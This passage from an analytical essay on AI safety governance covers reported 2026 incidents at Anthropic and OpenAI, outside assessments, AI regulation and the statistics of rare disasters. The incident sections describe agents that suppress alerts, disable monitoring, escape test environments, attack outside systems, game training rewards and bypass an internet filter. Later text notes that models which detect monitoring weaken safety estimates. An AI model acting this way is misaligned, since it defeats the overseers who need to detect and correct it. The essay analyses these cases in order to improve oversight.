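The survey evidence transfers less well to AI because those studies mostly count fairly common injuries to workers, while AI incidents often harm outsiders and the worst ones have never happened. A company that is good at preventing ordinary injuries can still be bad at preventing disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, executives were on board to praise the crew for going seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

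AI companies also face a danger that NASA did not, because an AI system can block the alerts that even staff with excellent habits rely on. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stopped in 2026

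In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models train, together with their scoring) for several weeks. Some were still waiting for manual review when the post appeared.

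Anthropic had already made larger changes in the spring. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing the model was learning to game its rewards. By April, the company was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, so for about a month it froze all changes to the environments used for its production models. Staff flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating, and allowed them back only after repairs.

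Also in April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better evidence of capacity than the August pauses, because Anthropic set aside product work before any public incident had forced it to.

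But the effort largely missed the area where the July incidents happened. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only used software to review a sample of the records afterwards. The company also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June, and more monitoring software would not have corrected either mistake.

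Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating, to find out what its checks were preventing. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments are dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much harm the April freeze prevented, because a normal training run with weaker checks would still include many sound environments.

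OpenAI mostly paused work after incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

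Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal). By 19 November, the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

Cancelling the release of a finished model is expensive, and it suggests that bad test results can change OpenAI's decisions. The number of pauses at either company is harder to interpret. A company might pause often because its staff are careful or because its safeguards keep failing, and it might never pause because it is safe or because it isn't looking for problems. Outsiders can learn more from how work restarts. Anthropic set conditions in advance for each team's return. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards,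 which leaves more room for a deadline to influence the decision.

### How outsiders have assessed the companies

Both companies wrote most of these accounts themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an outside view of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR then considered whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

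METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The report appeared on 19 May, about a week before an OpenAI team first saw an agent using an improvised message board. METR had not predicted that event, but it had given a good warning about where the danger lay.

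METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but it acknowledges that the first round could not hold companies to account. Any participant could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also remove private information, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, partly to protect its working relationships. METR takes no payment for such assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it needs access that only the companies can give.

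For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI safety index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported. On governance and accountability, the part of the index closest to organisational capacity, Anthropic received a B and four of the nine companies failed.

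These grades depend heavily on what companies publish. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Within six weeks, agents in one of OpenAI's risk tests attacked another company. OpenAI may well have had the broadest set of tests, but the grade did not show whether it could run them safely.

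### California's allegations about OpenAI's culture

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the breach was the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of stonewalling its investigation.

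According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

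OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the breach, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

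Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents. That weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture is unusually bad, but the culture could still be bad. The public evidence can't settle whether it is. Staff and leaders at OpenAI missed warnings before the breach, but they may have done so out of ignorance rather than a preference for speed. The Columbia board was better able to distinguish between these causes because it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. If the case goes forward, California may be able to get internal messages and sworn testimony that no voluntary assessor has seen.

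### Does competition override culture?

A good culture might last only until a competitor gets close. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers want Anthropic to restore its pledge.

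The usual defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful companies take the lead. This is plausible if the others would continue anyway and are in fact less careful. But every company can say this about its competitors, and a pledge with such an exception protects people least when the race is close, which is when they most need protection.

A second reply is that Anthropic could still put safety first without the pledge, since it carried out its April freeze and August pauses after dropping it. Those measures are some evidence for this, but they lasted weeks and left most of the business running. They don't show whether Anthropic would stop developing a leading model for six months while a competitor overtook it. The financial pressure may also grow, since Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November.

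Pressure can also come from sources other than competition. NASA had no commercial rival for the shuttle, but it had a February 2004 deadline for delivering a part of the International Space Station, and managers were given a screensaver that counted down to it. Airlines compete fiercely and are very safe, partly because the same minimum rules apply to all of them. Anthropic now asks for something similar. In its August post, it distinguished slowing its own work, which it could do alone, from slowing the whole industry, which it said would require a lawful and verifiable mechanism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include, along with steps that Anthropic has taken alone, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

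### Which measures could people track?

The number of reported problems can be a misleading measure of safety. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to report them. A rise in reports from an AI company could likewise be a good sign. The measures below are more informative about how a company responds to problems, though the company could manipulate any of them.

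| Measure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first warning to a stop | Whether staff have the authority to act and use it | Staff may record the warning late |
| Dismissed alerts that turn out to be real | Whether reviewers take alerts seriously | The company may choose which alerts to recheck |
| Safety objections that executives overrule | Whether authority survives a disagreement | Staff may stop objecting if they always lose |
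| Pauses that end only after the team meets written conditions | Whether deadlines decide when work restarts | The conditions may be too easy |
| Repeated anonymous staff surveys | Whether employees think managers care about safety | Employees may fear that managers will identify them |
| Share of staff and computing power devoted to safety | Whether capacity keeps up with growth | Managers may relabel product work as safety work |
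| Public safety goals met on time | Whether plans lead to action | The company may set modest goals |

Some data for measuring this capacity already exists. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious warnings gives outsiders a standard to check the company against. In the Hugging Face case, the tests continued for eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board, apart from a short break in early July, before OpenAI shut them down. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* publishes goals so readers can see which ones the company meets, and many of these goals need work from several departments.

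Dismissed alerts also take little effort to check. Suppose staff dismiss 900 alerts in a year, an auditor re-examines 90 of them at random, and two prove to have been real. The best estimate is that staff wrongly dismissed about 20, but because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from two to about 70. A larger sample would narrow the range, and repeating the check each year would show whether reviewers were improving. Auditors may soon be able to do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

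A company can also test its capacity directly with unannounced drills, as hospitals and fire services do. A small team could stage an agent's escape from a test environment, then record how long it took anyone to notice, who decided what to do, and whether the work stopped. To learn about its culture as well, the company would have to hold some drills just before a launch.

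## What kind of regulation suits a problem that is never finished?

A company that runs safety drills can stop running them when a competitor gets close, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A government can hold every developer to the same rules. On the solution view, the most important rule is that nobody may build or release a system beyond a stated level of capability until somebody has shown that it is safe. On the management view, no single demonstration could settle whether a system is safe, so the government needs supervisors who keep checking and rules it can revise.

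### Gates and halts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt dangerous AI development for a long time. MIRI says the alignment problem is "not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, governments regulate as lightly as they do today. In another, countries sabotage each other's AI projects to slow them down. The team considers all but one of the four unacceptably dangerous. In that one, governments first build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development (an "off switch") and then probably use it to impose a long halt.

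Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how a halt might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify how owners used them. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could resume without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

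MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave the main argument for a halt in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He thinks today's AI systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once a system could succeed, people would have no second chance to learn from a mistake. He compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who put extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans are sensible, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, he wants governments to stop training of general-purpose AI while researchers continue with specialised systems, such as those for cancer research.

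If Soares is right about that last step, supervision cannot replace a gate, because supervisors work by correcting failures and nobody could correct this one. People who expect AI to improve smoothly doubt that the danger will arrive so abruptly.

Deciding where to put a gate is also difficult in practice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals, including one that would prohibit any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations (basic computer calculations). Governments can measure computing power more easily than capability, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent just $6 million training its capable R1 model, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. As developers learn to train better models with less computing power,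 a fixed limit will let through more dangerous systems each year. Officials would therefore have to keep revising the limit even under a halt.

It is also unclear what would open the gate. One proposal in the treaty review would ban the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", but somebody would have to decide what counted as adequate. Researchers have no accepted way to prove or test that a superhuman system is safe, so for now a gate amounts to a ban of unknown length. Supporters can fairly reply that no one should build a system until someone knows how to show that it is safe.

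Legislators have mostly avoided gates. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. Critics called this "kill switch" requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to openly released models, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

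In spring 2026, the White House came close to requiring safety checks before AI models could be released, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. But that same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. A government can evidently restrict a model quickly when it already has the legal power and sees a threat to national security.

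Some politicians want to go much further and ban superintelligence. The campaigner Andrea Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the first such bill on 8 September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation.

### Rules that expect to change

Adaptive regulation means planning a rule's revision when writing the rule. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether an AI agent can escape from its test environment. Legislators could order the regulator to review the test every year and publish its reasons for keeping or changing it. They could make the requirement expire after three years unless they vote to renew it. Or they could require developers to follow "the current technical standard" and let a specialist body update that standard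 without a legislative vote.

These devices often disappoint. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set its standard for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%. It finished that review only because campaigners had sued and won. Expiry dates can end a rule that may still be needed. In July 2023, Congress failed to renew the programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists, though nobody had concluded that the plants had become safe. Federal inspectors lost their authority over high-risk sites overnight.

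In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used a stricter definition, under which a regulator practises planned adaptation only if it revises its rules when relevant knowledge appears and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. They surveyed American environmental, health and safety regulation and found only a few genuine examples. A review clause is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. It works better if the regulator has a steady supply of evidence and outsiders can force the regulator to act, as the campaigners did over lead.

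Standing oversight can supply the evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at almost every nuclear power plant. They have an office on site and can go anywhere in the plant. The NRC moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. It grades their findings by severity, from green for minor problems through white and yellow to red. As findings accumulate, the plant faces more inspections, and in the most serious cases the NRC does not let it operate.

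Bank supervisors work in a similar way. Teams of examiners monitor the largest American banks all year, read confidential records and order managers to fix weaknesses. The Federal Reserve also tests how banks would fare in an imaginary recession, which it redesigns every year so that preparing for last year's version isn't enough. Banks that would lose more in the recession have to hold more capital.

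An AI inspector of this kind would sit near the people running a large training run, read the alerts as they came in and report to a public authority. Embedded evaluators come closest today, but the companies choose them and set the terms. Nuclear regulation also requires a licence before a reactor can start, but the NRC continues its oversight after granting one.

### What the present laws allow

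Existing rules for advanced AI differ most in what officials can do after a law has passed.

| Law or agreement | What can change without a new statute | Who may inspect | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each company's own safety framework | No state inspectors | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The code of practice, the computing threshold and the list of models under the strictest duties | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | Required repairs, fines, restriction or recall |
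| New York's RAISE Act | Regulations issued by a new state office | The office reviews what companies file | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors' methods | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | The law contains no power to shut a model down |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The list of registered auditors | Independent auditors | Depends on which state law the company has broken |
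| White House accord | Whatever the signatories agree to change | Auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty |

California leaves most of the rule-writing to the companies. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

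The result is that each company sets its own conditions for deploying a model, and the state can punish it for ignoring them. In the framework it wrote to satisfy both California and the EU, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A company could lawfully weaken its framework as long as it explained the change publicly. That requirement would at least have drawn attention to a change like the one Anthropic made to its pause pledge.

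The state has much less freedom to adapt than the companies do. An earlier draft let the Attorney General update the law through regulations, but FPF reports that the final version replaced this with advice from the Department of Technology. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the department will advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. If a model released in February 2027 showed that the threshold misses dangerous systems, the department could wait until 1 January 2028 to report it. If legislators passed a bill that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the problem appeared.

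SB 53 also does not create inspectors. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. CSIS found that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final vote. The San Francisco Public Press reports that technology companies had lobbied to weaken the bill.

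In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that a rule made too early may lock in a mistake, while waiting for certainty may leave people exposed. The law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, then verifies what they say. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto.

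In the year since the law passed, California has trusted AI companies more than it has verified what they say. The Hugging Face breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, and the state eventually took OpenAI to court. Singer and colleagues agree that California has to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until January 2027, so there has been little chance to see whether the evidence collected under the law will change anything.

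The EU has the strongest powers on the list. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, while California could seek at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

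The Commission first asks a company for information, and if the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In extreme cases it can withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies, and the requests were not findings of wrongdoing, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported.

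The EU can also adapt without passing a new act. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, but the AI Office can designate a smaller model it considers just as dangerous. The details of compliance are in a voluntary code of practice, which is easier to revise than the act. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a report on each covered model before release. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months. This is the nearest thing in present AI law to the regular review of a power plant, though the company writes the report itself.

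The main weakness of Europe's AI Act may be when it applies rather than how strong it is. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, points out that the act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. That could exclude the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This disagreement will matter as soon as the Commission tries to act on an internal test.

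New York and Illinois each add something that SB 53 lacks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. Illinois will require annual audits. An early version of RAISE also required outside evaluation, but New York removed this requirement from the final text after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. A year is still a long time between audits when a developer may release several models in that period, and an audit's value depends on what the auditors can see.

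California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence. Good auditors could eventually make up for the lack of state inspectors. SB 53 still lets a developer decide whether to use outside assessors and requires it only to disclose how far they were involved.

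The White House accord is the easiest of these arrangements to change or abandon. President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, so a company that received a damning audit would answer mainly to its own directors and a displeased administration.

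A federal law could also override the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would replace state AI laws. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as a nuisance. If Congress acts before Illinois has carried out its first audit, it will not have the results to learn from.

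### Can supervisors keep up?

Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can. Around the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one contributor moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, but another went to Anthropic and an adviser went to OpenAI. The EU is trying to overcome the shortage by bringing in experts. It has a scientific panel of 60 experts and, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

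Governments could also make the industry pay for its own regulation. In the United States, nuclear plants and national banks pay most of their regulators' costs through compulsory fees. They do not choose their inspectors, which makes this arrangement safer than letting a developer hire its own auditor. A state with a register of auditors could do the same by charging each developer a fee and assigning the auditor itself.

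Even a well-funded supervisor depends on the company it oversees for information and is tempted to stay on good terms with it. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine models without relying only on what developers tell it. Rotating inspectors, as the NRC does, helps reduce the temptation.

Regulators also need to make companies fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix these problems. An AI regulator could set a deadline for each serious finding. A developer that missed the deadline would have to stop the activity concerned unless a senior official gave public reasons for an extension.

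The complaint that regulators move too slowly is partly about writing rules and partly about using them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against inspectors, who can respond to a new danger under powers they already hold. The Commission sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining its powers, while SB 53 gives nobody in California a comparable way to ask questions.

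Supervision can also change companies' behavior without a fine. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the UK's data protection regulator spent two years examining how leading AI developers handle personal information and found that many did not know well enough whether their training data contained personal details. Several major developers then improved their practices or promised to. Privacy is easier to supervise than misalignment, the promised changes may not happen, and two years is a long time in AI. But the regulator got these results through persistent questioning, under a law that Parliament had not written with these models in mind.

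### When supervision makes a risk look normal

The case that should most worry supporters of standing oversight comes from the nuclear industry. In autumn 2001, NRC staff suspected that reactors of a certain design had cracks in the lids of their pressure vessels. They drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner objected, and the NRC agreed to wait until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid at one point, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water.

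The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout. Its inspector general found that the agency had delayed the shutdown in large part to spare the owner the cost of closing early. He also criticised the agency for informally demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof in the same way before the loss of Columbia. A firm rule that the plant must pass inspection by 31 December or close would have exposed the hole weeks earlier.

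An AI supervisor who reads a report every month about agents escaping from a test, and sees no harm follow, may likewise come to regard escapes as a normal part of research. Comparisons between models could make this worse. The EU's code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if a new model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough. If each new model carries 10% more risk than the last, and everyone accepts that as similar, then after ten new models the risk is about 2.6 times its original level, though nobody approved an increase that large. Regulators can guard against this by comparing every model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

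They can also decide in advance which findings will stop the work, as the NRC does for the worst plants on its scale. OpenAI now accepts something like this in principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules that evolve with the technology, and for shared safety limits that determine when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has an interest in helping to write those limits. Still, a supervisor with the legal power to enforce them could be both adaptive and strict.

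Soares could reply that a stopping rule is useless if the first clear warning is the disaster itself, or if a model hides the evidence. Regulators could respond by setting the limit well below the capability level at which a mistake would be irreversible. The lower they set it, the more their supervision resembles MIRI's gate. How low it needs to be depends partly on whether the failures people have already seen would give any warning of the ones they most fear.

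## How much can experience in use show about rare disasters?

A clean record lets people put an upper limit on how often an AI system causes disasters. Suppose an agent completes *n* tasks without a disaster, and every task carries the same independent chance, *p*, of causing one. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were any higher, that chance would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on *p*.

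After 300 tasks without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a disaster, or about 4.7 million if one of them ends in disaster. A popular service can handle that many in days, but at that volume even a low rate can mean frequent disasters. If the service handles three million tasks a week, a week without a disaster is still compatible with a rate of almost one in a million, which would average about three disasters a week.

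### What a clean record predicts

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep running. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing has a *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) chance of running for a further time *t* without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. By the same formula, ten years without an AI disaster would give a 17% chance of avoiding one for the next fifty.

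American aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An observer relying on testing alone would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to expect even odds that the next billion hours would also be free of failure.

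Observers usually know something about a system before they test it. But when the test is short compared with the period the claim covers, nearly all their confidence has to come from that earlier knowledge. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone wants a program to have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and tests it for a thousand. To be confident in that claim after the test, the person has to believe it almost fully beforehand.

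The record of earlier products is limited evidence about a new one. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten models without a disaster, the probability that the eleventh also avoids one would be about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. This is a problem for iterative deployment, which relies on each model resembling the last.

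Testers also tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. In one set of test data the two researchers analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

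Faster computers have since made it possible to run far more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept this but say that the limit then comes from other doubts, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is correct. They also deny that the earlier paper set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, as many readers believed it did, since how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

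### Why the bound is weaker for AI

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the system and its use stay the same. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year until 15 January 1990, when a large part of the long-distance network failed for about nine hours. Engineers traced the failure to a software update installed the month before. AI developers change their models far more often. Strictly, each change resets the count to zero, and the old record still counts as evidence only to the extent that developers can argue the change was harmless. This applies to repairs too, since a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

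A change in users can also raise the rate of disasters, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model causes a disaster in one of every 1,000 tasks of a certain kind, such as moving money between banks, and never in other tasks. If these tasks make up one in 10,000 of all tasks, the overall rate is one in 10 million, and there is a 74% chance of seeing no disasters in three million tasks. If banks then adopt the model and such tasks rise to a tenth of the total, the overall rate becomes one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the bound that the clean record seemed to establish.

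Copies of one model can also fail together. If agents work in groups of 1,000 that share information and go wrong as a group, three million tasks amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on a group's failure rate is one in 1,000. Unnoticed failures also go uncounted, so if monitors catch half of all failures, the bound doubles.

A model that can detect tests or monitoring weakens the argument more, because the bound then covers only the tasks the model classified as monitored.

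### How fast the risk has to fall

On the management view, the work never ends, so small yearly risks add up. A constant 0.5% chance of disaster each year leaves about a 78% chance of no disaster over 50 years, 61% over 100 years, and 37% over 200 years.

Now suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every year. The first year is twice as dangerous as under the constant risk, but by the fourth year the total risk is lower. The yearly risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%, so the chance of no disaster never falls below about 98%, however long people continue.

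Safety managers therefore have to reduce a risk faster than new capabilities increase it, because holding it at a low level is not enough. If better safeguards halve the risk each year and more powerful models double it, the risk stays the same. Any limit on how far safeguards can reduce the risk also matters. If the halving stops at 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is about 94% instead of 98%, and it keeps falling over longer periods. Research aimed at a solution would be valuable if it lowered that limit, even if supervision were still needed.

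Nobody could confirm by waiting that the yearly risk of disaster was below 0.5%. With one trial a year, that would take about 600 years without a disaster.

### How nuclear engineers use near misses

Nuclear engineers faced this problem early, because they could not wait for enough meltdowns to measure how likely one was. They instead study events in which the first steps of an accident occurred but the rest did not, and estimate how often the remaining steps would follow.

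In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. About half the core melted.

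An analyst could have used the first event to estimate the chance of the second. If valves stick open once in every 100 years of reactor operation, operators miss the problem one time in 20, and the remaining safeguards then fail one time in 100, the rate of meltdowns by this route is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 200,000 reactor-years. Confirming that rate from a record with no such meltdowns would take 600,000 reactor-years, and the world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 in total. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made such estimates since 1979. It calculated that the corroded lid at Davis-Besse added about six in 1,000 to the chance of core damage there in the year before the corrosion was discovered.

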